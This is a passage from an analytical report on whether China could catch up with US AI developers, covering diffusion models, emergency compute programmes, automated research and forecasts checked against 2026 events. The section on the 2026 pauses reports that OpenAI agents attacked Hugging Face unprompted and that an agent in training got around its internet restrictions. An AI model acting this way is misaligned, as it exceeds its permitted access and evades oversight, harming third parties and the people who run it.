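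The same comparison suggests that the fitted follower is too weak at its own research. A laboratory would need about 4 per cent of the leader's compute to reach a speed of 0.203. In Gan's full version, where compute grows and better models speed up research, it would need only 1.7 per cent. Chinese developers have more than that, although weaker software and a shortage of chips for experiments could explain part of the difference.

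### Adding an emergency programme

Gan does not model an emergency programme, so the calculations below are new. They use the constant-speed formula and start from Gan's lag of six months and catch-up time of 12 months.

Suppose the programme raises the follower's research compute tenfold, roughly what pooling might do for a company the size of DeepSeek if it worked well. With square-root returns, the follower's own research becomes 3.16 times as fast, and a rises from 0.203 to 0.642. If the leader stops, catch-up time is ln(1 + 0.798/0.642)/0.133, or about six months, half what it would be without the extra compute.

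If the leader keeps moving, however, the programme narrows the gap but never closes it. Each month the leader adds 1 to the gap and the follower takes away a + δG, so the gap settles where the two balance, at (1 − a)/δ. That is six months without the programme and 0.358/0.133, or about 2.7 months, with it. The follower learns less from the leader as it gets closer, and it stops gaining when its total speed falls to the leader's. After a year with the programme, the lag is still 3.4 months.

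To close the gap, the follower's own research has to be faster than the leader's entire progress, because diffusion disappears when the two are level. The follower's research would have to become at least 4.9 times as fast, which takes about 24 times the compute. At exactly 4.9 times, the gap shrinks towards zero without reaching it, so catching up within a reasonable time takes more compute. In Gan's full version, the follower would need nearly 60 times the compute, because its own research starts out slower.

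The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its compute better than the United States did. The formula supports this only if the concentrated project ends up with about as much research compute as the leading American company, or uses its compute better. A project that has less compute and uses it no better can come close to the leader, but it can't catch up while the leader keeps advancing.

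### How much depends on the returns to compute

If research speed were proportional to compute, a tenfold increase would raise a to 2.03, about twice the leader's speed. The follower would then need about four months to overtake a leader that kept moving, or two and a half months to catch one that had stopped. The same tenfold increase can therefore leave the follower permanently behind or put it ahead within about four months, depending on how research speed is assumed to scale with compute, which Gan does not estimate from data.

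If speed rises with compute to the power p, square-root returns mean p = 0.5 and proportional returns mean p = 1. With ten times the compute, the follower can overtake a steady leader once p is above about 0.69, which is fairly close to Gan's assumption. At p = 0.75, the follower would need 14 months.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses a rule of thumb that points towards the higher end. It equates ten times the compute with a time advantage of about one to two years. In this example, the follower would gain 14 months within a year if returns were proportional, going from six months behind to about eight months ahead, but less than three months with square-root returns. The rule is weak evidence for proportional returns because the post gives no derivation, and because the rule concerns how good a model each side can train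 with its compute, while p describes how fast research moves.

| Change for the follower | Catch-up time if the leader stops | Result if the leader keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | Lag stays at 6 months |
| 10 times the compute, square-root returns | 6 months | Lag settles near 2.7 months |
| 10 times the compute, proportional returns | 2.5 months | Overtakes after about 4 months |
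| Diffusion rate doubles | 8 months | Lag settles at 3 months |
| 10 times the compute (square-root) and double diffusion | Under 5 months | Lag settles near 1.3 months |

If the leader keeps advancing, doubling the diffusion rate helps the follower almost as much as having ten times the compute. The follower then closes 26.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month by learning from the leader, instead of 13.3 per cent. It could do this by, for example, distilling more, hiring more of the leader's staff or stealing more of its methods. A planner with few chips might therefore gain more from spies and recruiters than from pooling chips, although diffusion can't put the follower ahead.

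### Changing the starting lag

The starting judgements matter about as much as the returns to compute. The table repeats the calculation for a tenfold increase with square-root returns, using other starting points.

| Starting lag and catch-up time | Own research as a share of progress | Catch-up time with the programme, leader stopped | Result with the programme, leader moving | Compute needed to match a moving leader |
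|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 months | 6% | 7.6 months | Lag settles near 3.5 months | About 280 times |
| 6 and 12 months | 20% | 6 months | Lag settles near 2.7 months | About 24 times |
| 8 and 12 months | 42% | 5 months | Overtakes after about 14 months | About 6 times |
| 8 and 16 months | 20% | 8 months | Lag settles near 3.6 months | About 24 times |

The follower with a four-month lag is in the worst position to overtake, despite its short lag. It would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped, so nearly all its progress must come from copying, and more compute for its own research would help little. A follower eight months behind with the same catch-up time does far more of its own research. A short lag therefore does not prove that an emergency programme would succeed. An analyst also needs to know how the follower keeps up.

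The third row is closest to the evidence on China, whose measured lag is about eight months and whose compute suggests a catch-up time of about a year. In that row, though, a tenfold increase in compute would give the follower more than the leader has. Based on the earlier chip count, a pooled Chinese project might have a third to a half as much compute as the leading American company. From the third row's starting point, that much compute would cut the catch-up time against a stopped leader from 12 months to between eight and 10. Against a moving leader, China would remain behind, with the lag settling between four and six months. These figures are probably a better guide to a Chinese programme than the tenfold case.

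If the United States were the follower, its own research would supply a larger share of its progress. Gan tests this kind of follower by keeping the lag at six months and increasing the follower's own research at the expense of diffusion. As diffusion's share falls from 81 per cent to 41, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6. A follower with the leader's full compute and no diffusion needs 4.4 months, which is less than its lag because compute has grown since the leader made the same progress. An American programme could have more compute than a Chinese leader, which should shorten the time further. But if the United States had fallen behind despite having more compute, it would evidently be using that compute less effectively, and the formula would overstate its speed.

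### A leader that changes speed

If the leader doubles its speed and the follower has no emergency programme, the gap settles at (2 − 0.203)/0.133, or 13.5 months of progress at the leader's old speed. The leader now makes that much progress in about 6.8 months, so the follower's lag in time is only slightly longer than before, although the difference in capability has more than doubled. If the leader stopped at that point, the follower would need 17 months to catch up, compared with 12 before the leader sped up.

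The lag is also misleading at first. For almost five months after the leader speeds up, it shrinks from six months to under five, while the capability gap grows from 6 to about 9.5. The lag shrinks because the follower has more to copy and so moves faster, while evaluators are still comparing it with models from before the leader sped up. A government watching only the lag could conclude that it was catching up in these months, when it was falling behind fastest. The lag then rises towards seven months.

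The publication Lawfare argues that when the leader accelerates, its competitors often speed up too, because knowledge is hard to keep from spreading. In the formula, doubling the leader's speed does eventually double the follower's without extra effort by the follower, but only because the follower has fallen further behind. Lawfare's example is OpenAI, which overtook Google using the transformer, a network design Google published in 2017. Diffusion alone can't explain that, because a company that only copied Google could not have passed it.

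An emergency programme would help the follower against a faster leader, but even after mobilising its entire AI industry, the follower would be further behind in capability than when it started. With ten times the compute and square-root returns, the capability gap settles at 10.2 and the lag at about five months.

A leader that slows down stays ahead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. Here, the leader could slow to about a fifth of its normal speed without losing first place. In Gan's full version, the leader normally puts half its compute into research but needs to keep only about 0.9 per cent there to stay ahead. If it keeps only 0.5 per cent there, it loses its lead after about 20 months.

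An emergency programme removes much of the leader's freedom to slow down. With a = 0.642, the leader has to keep nearly two-thirds of its normal speed. If it slowed to half, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. A leader planning to slow down therefore has good reason to find out how much compute its rival could mobilise, even if the rival has shown no sign of mobilising.

A follower that overtakes a paused leader may not stay ahead either. Gan describes a follower that secretly keeps developing AI throughout a 36-month pause and passes the level at which the leader stopped. The leader restarts and still reaches the end of the scenario first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed.

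### Adding the delays

The calculations so far assume that the extra compute is in use from the first day. The evidence from 2016 to 2026 suggested that orders take three to 12 months to reach the laboratories after a leader's announcement. If connecting the chips and adapting the software takes another three months, which is a guess, the total delay is six to 15 months.

These delays matter less if the leader has stopped, because the follower closes most of the gap without a programme. If the leader keeps moving, the lag stays at six months until the programme starts to work, so each month of delay adds a month to the catch-up time. The table assumes the tenfold increase with square-root returns. It counts from the day the leader stops or, for a moving leader, from its announcement.

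| Delay before the programme works | Leader stopped: follower draws level | Leader moving: lag falls to 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 7 |
| 3 months | Month 7 | Month 10 |
| 6 months | Month 8 or 9 | Month 13 |
| 9 months | Month 10 | Month 16 |
| 12 months | Month 12, without help from the programme | Month 19 |
| 15 months | Month 12, without help from the programme | Month 22 |

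If the leader has stopped, a slow government would therefore gain nothing from a programme, because its companies would catch up first. If the leader keeps advancing, even a quick response takes more than a year to cut the lag by a third. With proportional returns, the follower would overtake the advancing leader between about month 10 and month 19, and most of that time would be delay.

Delay does the most harm when the leader has just doubled its speed. The gap then grows from 6 to 11.2 during a nine-month delay. After that, the programme slowly narrows the gap towards 10.2, so it does little more than stop the gap from growing.

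### What the model leaves out

In the formula, diffusion happens at a fixed rate, but a theft can deliver a whole model at once. The gap then falls to zero and reopens, because at first the follower has only its own research to rely on. After a year, the gap is back to 4.8 months without an emergency programme, but only 2.1 months with one that provides ten times the compute, because the follower can do more with what it stole. Theft and an emergency programme together therefore help the follower more than either does alone.

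Governments and companies can also change the rate. According to the formula, if the follower's own research stayed the same, halving all diffusion would eventually produce a 12-month lag, the low end of Anthropic's projection, and cutting it by three-quarters would produce a 24-month lag, the high end. Distillation is only one channel, so blocking it alone would probably not be enough. The lag would also take time to grow, reaching only about nine months a year after a halving. Tighter chip controls would add to the lag by slowing the follower's own research.

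Gan compares such measures in the full version of the model. Halving the diffusion rate lengthens the catch-up time by 2.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. The cuts differ in size, so this doesn't show that secrecy works better than chip controls. Small equal cuts to diffusion and to the follower's own research have the same effect, with a 10 per cent cut to either adding about 0.6 months.

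A follower's own security rules could also reduce diffusion. If secrecy and travel limits cut what its researchers learned from abroad by a third, the lag under the tenfold programme would settle at four months instead of 2.7, which would remove more than a third of the programme's benefit.

Assuming constant speeds is another simplification. In Gan's full version, compute doubles every six months, and research becomes ten times as productive between the start and the end of the scenario. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), attributes the productivity gain to automated AI research. If both countries paused, the follower's catch-up time would fall from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, because its unused compute would keep growing. The constant-speed results are most reliable for periods of a year or less, and become less so as chips accumulate.

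Several other omissions could change the answer:

- The leader doesn't react. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but an American government that saw a Chinese crash programme might start one of its own, cut off rented chips or protect its laboratories better.
- Nothing flows back. Diffusion stops once the follower is ahead, although the former leader could start copying. The overtaking dates can still hold, but any lead after them would probably be smaller than the formula implies.
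- Each country has a single frontier. In reality, a programme built around one laboratory might slow the others by taking their chips, and a leader with several strong companies is less likely to stall.
- Learning from the leader costs no compute. A follower needs chips to train on the leader's outputs or test its methods, so an increase in compute could speed up diffusion too. The formula leaves this out and may understate what pooling would achieve.
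- Capability is a single number. A follower could match the leader at finding software flaws long before it matched it at scientific research.
- The formula says nothing about scale, which depends on the supply of new chips.

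## How the leader's own speed changes the answer

An emergency programme that could nearly catch up with a leader moving at today's pace may fall further behind if the leader doubles its speed. If the leader slows down instead, the follower may not need an emergency programme. Both were real possibilities in 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in September that AI was advancing faster because it was helping to build its successors, and by the end of November his company had postponed training its next model.

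### How automated research could widen a lead

When AI automates AI research, a better model can write training software and run experiments faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it becomes very fast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the loop may extend beyond software, because AI could also help design and produce better chips, and its successes attract investment that pays for more research and hardware.

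AI speeds up the leader's research first because the leader has the better model. Suppose its newest model makes its research 50 per cent faster, while the model it had eight months ago made it only 20 per cent faster. A follower eight months behind has a model like the older one. Each month, the leader makes progress that used to take 1.5 months and the follower makes progress that used to take 1.2, so the gap in capability grows by 0.3 months of progress at the old pace.

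If the follower repeats the leader's path eight months later, its lag stays at eight months, even though each of those months contains more progress. The lag grows only if the follower gains less from automation than the leader did at the same stage. A shortage of chips could cause this, because AI systems doing research need compute both to run and to conduct experiments.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

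Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of this loop. He gave no measurements of the acceleration, but the companies have published figures on automation. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the intern's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

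These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. If programming takes 40 per cent of a team's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project takes 64 per cent as long as before. The team's speed rises by just over half, because it still has to choose experiments and wait for them to finish.

Test scores show no sustained doubling in the rate of progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best American score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 to GPT-6 Astra, the rate was about 20 points a year. This could be the start of an acceleration, but a rate measured up to a strong release tends to be high.

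Amodei thinks that AI can't yet build its successor without people, though it may be able to soon. A planner should therefore allow for a much faster leader in 2027 without assuming that the acceleration has already happened. The lag can't show whether it has, because in Gan's formula the lag shrinks for the first few months after the leader speeds up.

### When a lead becomes decisive

A leader that pulls far enough ahead might gain a military advantage that its rival can't undo. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could locate and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if the AI were far more capable than people. Bauschard (2026), in *The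 Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. His question is a good one for a lead of eight months, but it has less force if AI eventually takes over manufacturing and logistics too.

In the RAND study by Sytsma, which models the economic route, the gaps in AI quality, use and hardware can widen one another. Better AI is easier to put to use, experience from using it improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The lead shrinks if the follower's copying and investment outweigh these effects.

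Much depends on λ, which describes how a lead in AI quality affects its own growth. Each year the lead grows by λ times its present size, plus whatever the leader gains from wider use. AI progress is self-reinforcing in the model when λ is above zero. Without gains from wider use, a lead halves in under five years if λ is −0.15 and doubles in about 17 months if λ is 0.5. The lead is measured on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it could take the leader's AI from 1.5 times as good as the follower's to 2.25 times as good.

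Nobody has measured λ for automated research, so Sytsma builds an upper limit from assumptions:

1. Recent software progress has been equivalent to doubling compute every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year.
2. Automation makes this progress four times as fast, which adds 3 × 1.4 = 4.2.
3. Half of the addition counts towards AI quality, and a quarter of that half remains as a lead after the follower has copied the rest.
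4. The result is 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which he rounds to 0.5.

He then ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most of the model's numbers at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of three, six, 12 or 24 months. The two sides converged in 20 to 24 per cent of runs, depending on the head start and how quickly investment responded. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in about half of all runs. Two economies that start level would reach that ratio if one grew about 26 percentage points a year faster than the other for 20 years.

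In the remaining runs the gap kept growing, but slowly, and after 20 years the leader was only about 30 per cent richer on average. A longer head start hardly changed how often the two sides converged, but it made extreme outcomes more common. When investment responded quickly, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46 per cent of runs with a three-month head start and in 62 per cent with a 24-month head start.

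### What a late response achieves

Sytsma also asked what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. He took only the runs that would otherwise end in a hundredfold gap and restarted them from the point where the gap reached fivefold, with countermeasures in place. One set of countermeasures restricts the leader's access to advanced compute, supply chains and infrastructure. The other limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

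| Follower's measures | Hundredfold gap prevented, self-reinforcing AI progress | Hundredfold gap prevented, no self-reinforcing AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on compute and supplies, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Restrictions on compute and supplies, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Restrictions on compute and supplies, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Limits on use in other countries, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

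The strong restrictions lower λ by 0.06, which makes it negative only in runs where it started below 0.06. Since λ ranges up to 0.5, the lead still grows by itself in most runs with self-reinforcing progress, and when the restrictions don't prevent a hundredfold gap, they delay it by little more than a year. Without self-reinforcing progress, the leader depends on income to buy hardware, hardware to widen use, and wider use to improve its AI, and the restrictions weaken several of these steps at once.

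These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made it positive in about five-eighths of the runs. A positive λ means progress is self-reinforcing, and in the model those runs never converge. If the range had stopped at 0.10, three-quarters of the draws would have been negative, and the share of runs that converge would have roughly doubled to 40 per cent or more. The 92.8 per cent figure rests on few cases, because only 82 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap did so without self-reinforcing progress.

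The measures are also aimed at the leader, so the table doesn't show what a catch-up programme would achieve. They would suit a trailing United States better than a trailing China, because the United States and its allies control most of the supply of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. China can withhold minerals, but it has no comparable control over American compute.

Acting early matters, whatever the exact percentages. When progress is self-reinforcing, the strong restrictions prevent a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of cases if the follower imposes them well before the leader's income is five times its own. Sytsma finds that earlier action generally does more than stronger action later. His equation suggests that if λ is 0.5, the lead in AI quality grows by 13 per cent during a government's three-month recognition delay and by 65 per cent during a 12-month one, before counting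 any gain from wider use. If λ is 0.1, a 12-month delay adds only about 10 per cent.

But a government that acts on the first worrying report may be responding to a false alarm. Sytsma recommends preparing options in advance, and some preparations would be cheap enough to make sense even if the alarm proved false. Officials could find out who owns the country's chips, agree terms for borrowing them, and adapt training software to several makes of chip. They could then delay the expensive steps until there was evidence that the leader's progress was speeding up its further progress. Sytsma suggests watching how fast AI use is growing, how heavily the leader is investing in hardware, and how much its models improve from experience with users.

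### Why a follower might keep up

A follower can also automate its research, and it doesn't need the leader's best model to begin. Any Chinese model that matches an earlier American one could do the same research work. If Chinese developers had enough compute, automation might speed up both sides and leave the lag in months unchanged.

Secrets also leak, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Sytsma's upper limit for λ already allows for some leakage by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra progress remains after copying. If only a tenth remained, the limit would fall from 0.53 to 0.21. But a leader that expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to guard its methods and keep its models in-house, so the past rate of leakage may overstate how much the follower could copy.

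AI may spread through the economy more slowly than research progresses on either side. Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre have argued that even a brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army. However, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

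Together, these objections make it less likely that a follower would be permanently shut out than a simple account of self-improvement implies. They are weakest on compute, because copied methods and slow factories give a follower time but not the chips to run as many AI researchers as the leader. A Chinese programme would benefit most from automation if it reserved a large part of its pooled chips for research, leaving fewer for users.

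### How far a leader can slow down

Amodei wants American companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he thinks rivalry with China limits how much they can slow down. In a September essay quoted by Qian, he argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow by more, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". By this rule, a country eight months ahead could reach each new capability up to eight months later than planned and still be first.

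The rule leaves him little room. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models become critically capable, yet in November he said American developers were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He would widen that lead with export controls and defences against distillation, and he also wants an agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* notes that such an agreement would have to deal with the risk of one side secretly breaking it.

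ChinaTalk argues that Amodei's rule is too strict because China would slow down as well. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or widen.

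Limits on compute would set the leader back more, but by less than their size suggests. If each step in capability takes three times as much compute as the last, a company that gives up half its compute falls back by about 0.6 of a step. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

Gan's formula supports ChinaTalk's conclusion when the follower has no emergency programme, but such a programme takes away much of the leader's freedom to slow down. The conclusion is therefore persuasive if China carries on as it is, but much less so if China mobilises while the United States is slowing down. Keeping models private also works only if their methods and weights don't leak.

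Qian has a different objection to the rule. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation. Nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so she argues that in practice the answer is always "larger". Amodei also wants the lead to be as large as possible, a goal that doesn't define when slowing becomes safe. People worry about China's electricity and talent even when its models trail on tests, but Qian doubts that either would change who leads during the slowdown itself.

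American companies could also undermine their own aim if they used automated research to build a lead and gain time for safety work, because they would speed up the process they wanted to slow. The blogger thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company encourages others to race by racing itself.

Qian's criticism shows that Amodei's rule is of little use without a numerical threshold, but it doesn't refute the rule, since a leader can slow down too much. A government could, for example, commit to slowing down unless the measured lag fell below four months, and check the figure after every major Chinese release. That would at least keep the requirement from rising with each new worry.

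Others think the lead is too short for the purpose, whatever number a government chooses. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he proposes that the United States pause AI research to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would have it resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

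### What the pauses of 2026 did to the lead

Both of the leading American developers slowed some of their work in 2026. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. For two weeks OpenAI paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. According to Reuters, it also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. By November OpenAI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the pauses did not halt its progress for long.

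Anthropic acted without being prompted by a particular incident. It delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. The company also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. The better this works, the less the delay shrinks the American lead, because Chinese developers can steal less.

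Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and it may be for a company whose American rivals are at most a few months away. Lifland's modelling suggests that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both can be right, because a company can release a model weeks late while its researchers keep improving the methods for the next one, and Anthropic's smaller experiments are continuing. Initial training is also a small part of the work by now. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis projection that it would take only 7 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026.

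Another kind of limit would slow the use of AI to develop better AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on later models, except for safety work, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that a legal requirement of that length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. If the lead were eight months and China did not slow down at all, the rule would take up about a quarter of the lead at the first milestone and around half at the second.

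So far there is no sign that the lag has shrunk. Most broad estimates from before the pauses put it at six to eight months, and ChinaTalk's December figure is six to seven. Chinese developers also had problems in the autumn, and other American companies carried on. Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. A pause by one company reduces the American lead only if no other American company makes up for the lost progress.

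The usual measurements also cannot show the effect of the pauses yet. Because the lag is about eight months, current readings still reflect American progress from the spring. Any effect of OpenAI's August pause would first appear around April 2027, and any effect of Anthropic's delay would appear from about July 2027.

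## Published forecasts compared with events

Several American authors have described how China would try to catch up in AI, and some of their predictions could be checked by December 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness* in 2024. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which China pools its compute, steals an American model and stays three to six months behind.

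Three later accounts give less detail about the mobilisation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the rule that ten times the compute is worth one to two years. Anthropic described two possible outcomes for 2028. Jacob Stokes of CNAS examined how both governments might behave once AGI is close.

| Account | Date | Trigger | Measures | Lag or catch-up | Key assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
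| Situational Awareness | 2024 | Beijing "wakes up to AGI" | Building faster than the US, stealing methods or weights | China matches the US, no date | Power limits the largest clusters more than chips do |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | 2025 | Beijing sees itself falling behind | Pooling compute from 2026, stealing methods and weights | 3–6 months behind through 2028 | The compute in the largest single project matters most |
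| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | None, China keeps its present strategy | Smuggling chips, copying methods, using AI widely | 1–2 years behind | Ten times the compute is worth 1–2 years |
| Anthropic, first scenario | May 2026 | Washington closes loopholes | US limits on chips and distillation | China 12–24 months behind in 2028 | Compute decides who leads |
| Anthropic, second scenario | May 2026 | Washington does not act | Distillation, smuggled and rented chips, wide use of AI | China a few months behind in 2028 | Loopholes stay open |
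| CNAS, *Superpowers and AGI* | August 2026 | AGI exists or is imminent | Choices in four phases, from neither state having AGI to both having it | None given | A state must still turn AGI into power |

Only the AI Futures Project and Alexander predict a lag without conditions. Aschenbrenner's forecast starts whenever the Chinese government begins to take AGI seriously, so it has no deadline. Anthropic's figures depend on what the US government does, and Stokes assumes that AGI is near.

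### The authors' interests

Anthropic has the most direct commercial interest, because it competes with cheaper Chinese models and the controls it recommends would slow their developers. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he gains if others share his expectations. The AI Futures Project says it worries most about AI that people can't control, and a close race makes its case for an international agreement more urgent. Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, was arguing that safety rules would not make America lose its lead, which is easier to show if the lead is long. CNAS sells no AI product, but it writes for American policymakers who want advice on dealing with a rival.

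The accounts are not independent of one another either. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT: AGI is near, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever builds it first will dominate for good. Aschenbrenner relies on all three, while Stokes questions the last. None of these accounts comes from China, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

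### The record by December 2026

| Prediction | What had happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| China starts centralising its AI work in 2026 (*AI 2027*) | No public sign of it, and more companies were building models | Not borne out so far |
| Centralisation is nearly complete by 2027 (*AI 2027*) | – | Too early |
| China steals a frontier model (*AI 2027*) | No publicly known theft | Too early |
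| China can steal the key methods and match the US (Aschenbrenner) | Security still looked weak, but China had not drawn level | Partly right |
| China stays 3–6 months behind (*AI 2027*) | 6–10 months | Slightly too short |
| China stays 1–2 years behind (Alexander) | 6–10 months | Too long |
| China falls 12–24 months behind by 2028 if Washington acts (Anthropic) | Washington had taken some of the steps | Too early |
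| China makes large numbers of AI chips in the 2030s (AI Futures Project) | A prototype EUV machine | Too early |

**Centralisation.** China's AI industry became more crowded in 2026. In June, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) described brutal competition among Chinese developers. In October, The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported that three big companies from other parts of the technology industry had started building their own language models. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with backing from Tencent. Private investors would probably be more cautious if they expected the state to absorb the company. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) calls the Chinese system "managed pluralism", which fits these events better than a single national laboratory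 does.

China did centralise some of its data. The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* describes a new state company that will combine data from different regions and industries. The company does not pool chips or researchers. Qian also doubts that China has a real advantage in data, because Chinese and American developers largely train their models on the same internet, and only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese.

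The Wire China, writing some time after April 2025, reported "no signs" of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-style project for AGI, though a project could exist in secret or be on its way. If Beijing decided to act in April 2026 because of Mythos, and orders took three to 12 months to reach the laboratories, they would arrive between July 2026 and April 2027. Connecting the chips might take another three months. The prediction about centralisation therefore seems to have the wrong start date, but it would be unfair to reject it completely before the summer of 2027.

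*AI 2027* places the theft of a frontier model's weights in February 2027, which is still ahead. No such theft had become public by early December 2026. The warning American agencies issued in September concerned distillation, not stolen weights (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to steal the most important methods unless American laboratories improved their security very soon. The weakness he described seems to persist. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that both companies were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. That level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the most capable states. The report relies on two anonymous sources, and Reuters could not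 verify it. He was probably right that China could steal a great deal, but China has not matched the United States as he expected it to.

*AI 2027* came close on the length of China's lag behind the United States. It forecast at most six months, and the measured lag is six to ten. Its explanation has held up less well. The scenario has China staying close by pooling compute and stealing model weights, but there is no public evidence that it has done either. Instead, separate Chinese companies stayed within ten months using their own research, rented chips and distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. If they could do that without a national project, a project might narrow the lag further than the scenario suggests, although the supply of rented chips and American model outputs is now shrinking.

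Alexander's prediction missed in the other direction. China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, and on his rule a sevenfold advantage is worth between 10 and 20 months (12 × log 7 / log 10 for the lower figure and twice that for the upper). The measured lag only just reaches 10 months at the top of its range. A similar calculation by the Institute for Progress, summarised by Heffernan, found that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give America a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation would roughly halve that lead. Without distillation, that works out at about 11 months for a tenfold advantage, just below Alexander's 12 to 24 months. His rule may therefore be roughly right about compute alone and still overstate the lag. He expected copying to help China, which he thought would otherwise fall four or five years behind, but he underestimated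 how much it would help.

Each forecast missed in the direction that suited its author's argument. Two cases are too few to show bias, but a forecast deserves a closer check when its author's argument depends on a long lead or a close race.

**Anthropic's scenarios.** The US government has taken several of the steps in the first scenario. It now restricts rented compute, and its agencies have joined the companies' campaign against distillation. The bill to limit repairs to chipmaking machines has not yet become law. The lag has not reached 12 months, but these measures are too recent to have had their full effect.

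The scenarios will be hard to judge because a nine-month lag in 2028 would be too short for the first and arguably too long for the second. Anthropic also warns in its introduction that Chinese companies could end up "even overtaking America", while the second scenario puts them only a few months behind. A clear test is possible in July 2028. If no Chinese model matches the best American model of July 2027 by then, the lag is at least 12 months. Anthropic's claim that China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030 will take longer to check.

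### Errors that recur

Analysts often treat plans as if they had already been achieved. Lin notes that China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. The date comes from China's 2017 plan, which JPMorganChase summarises as aiming to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China is still months behind six years after the 2020 deadline.

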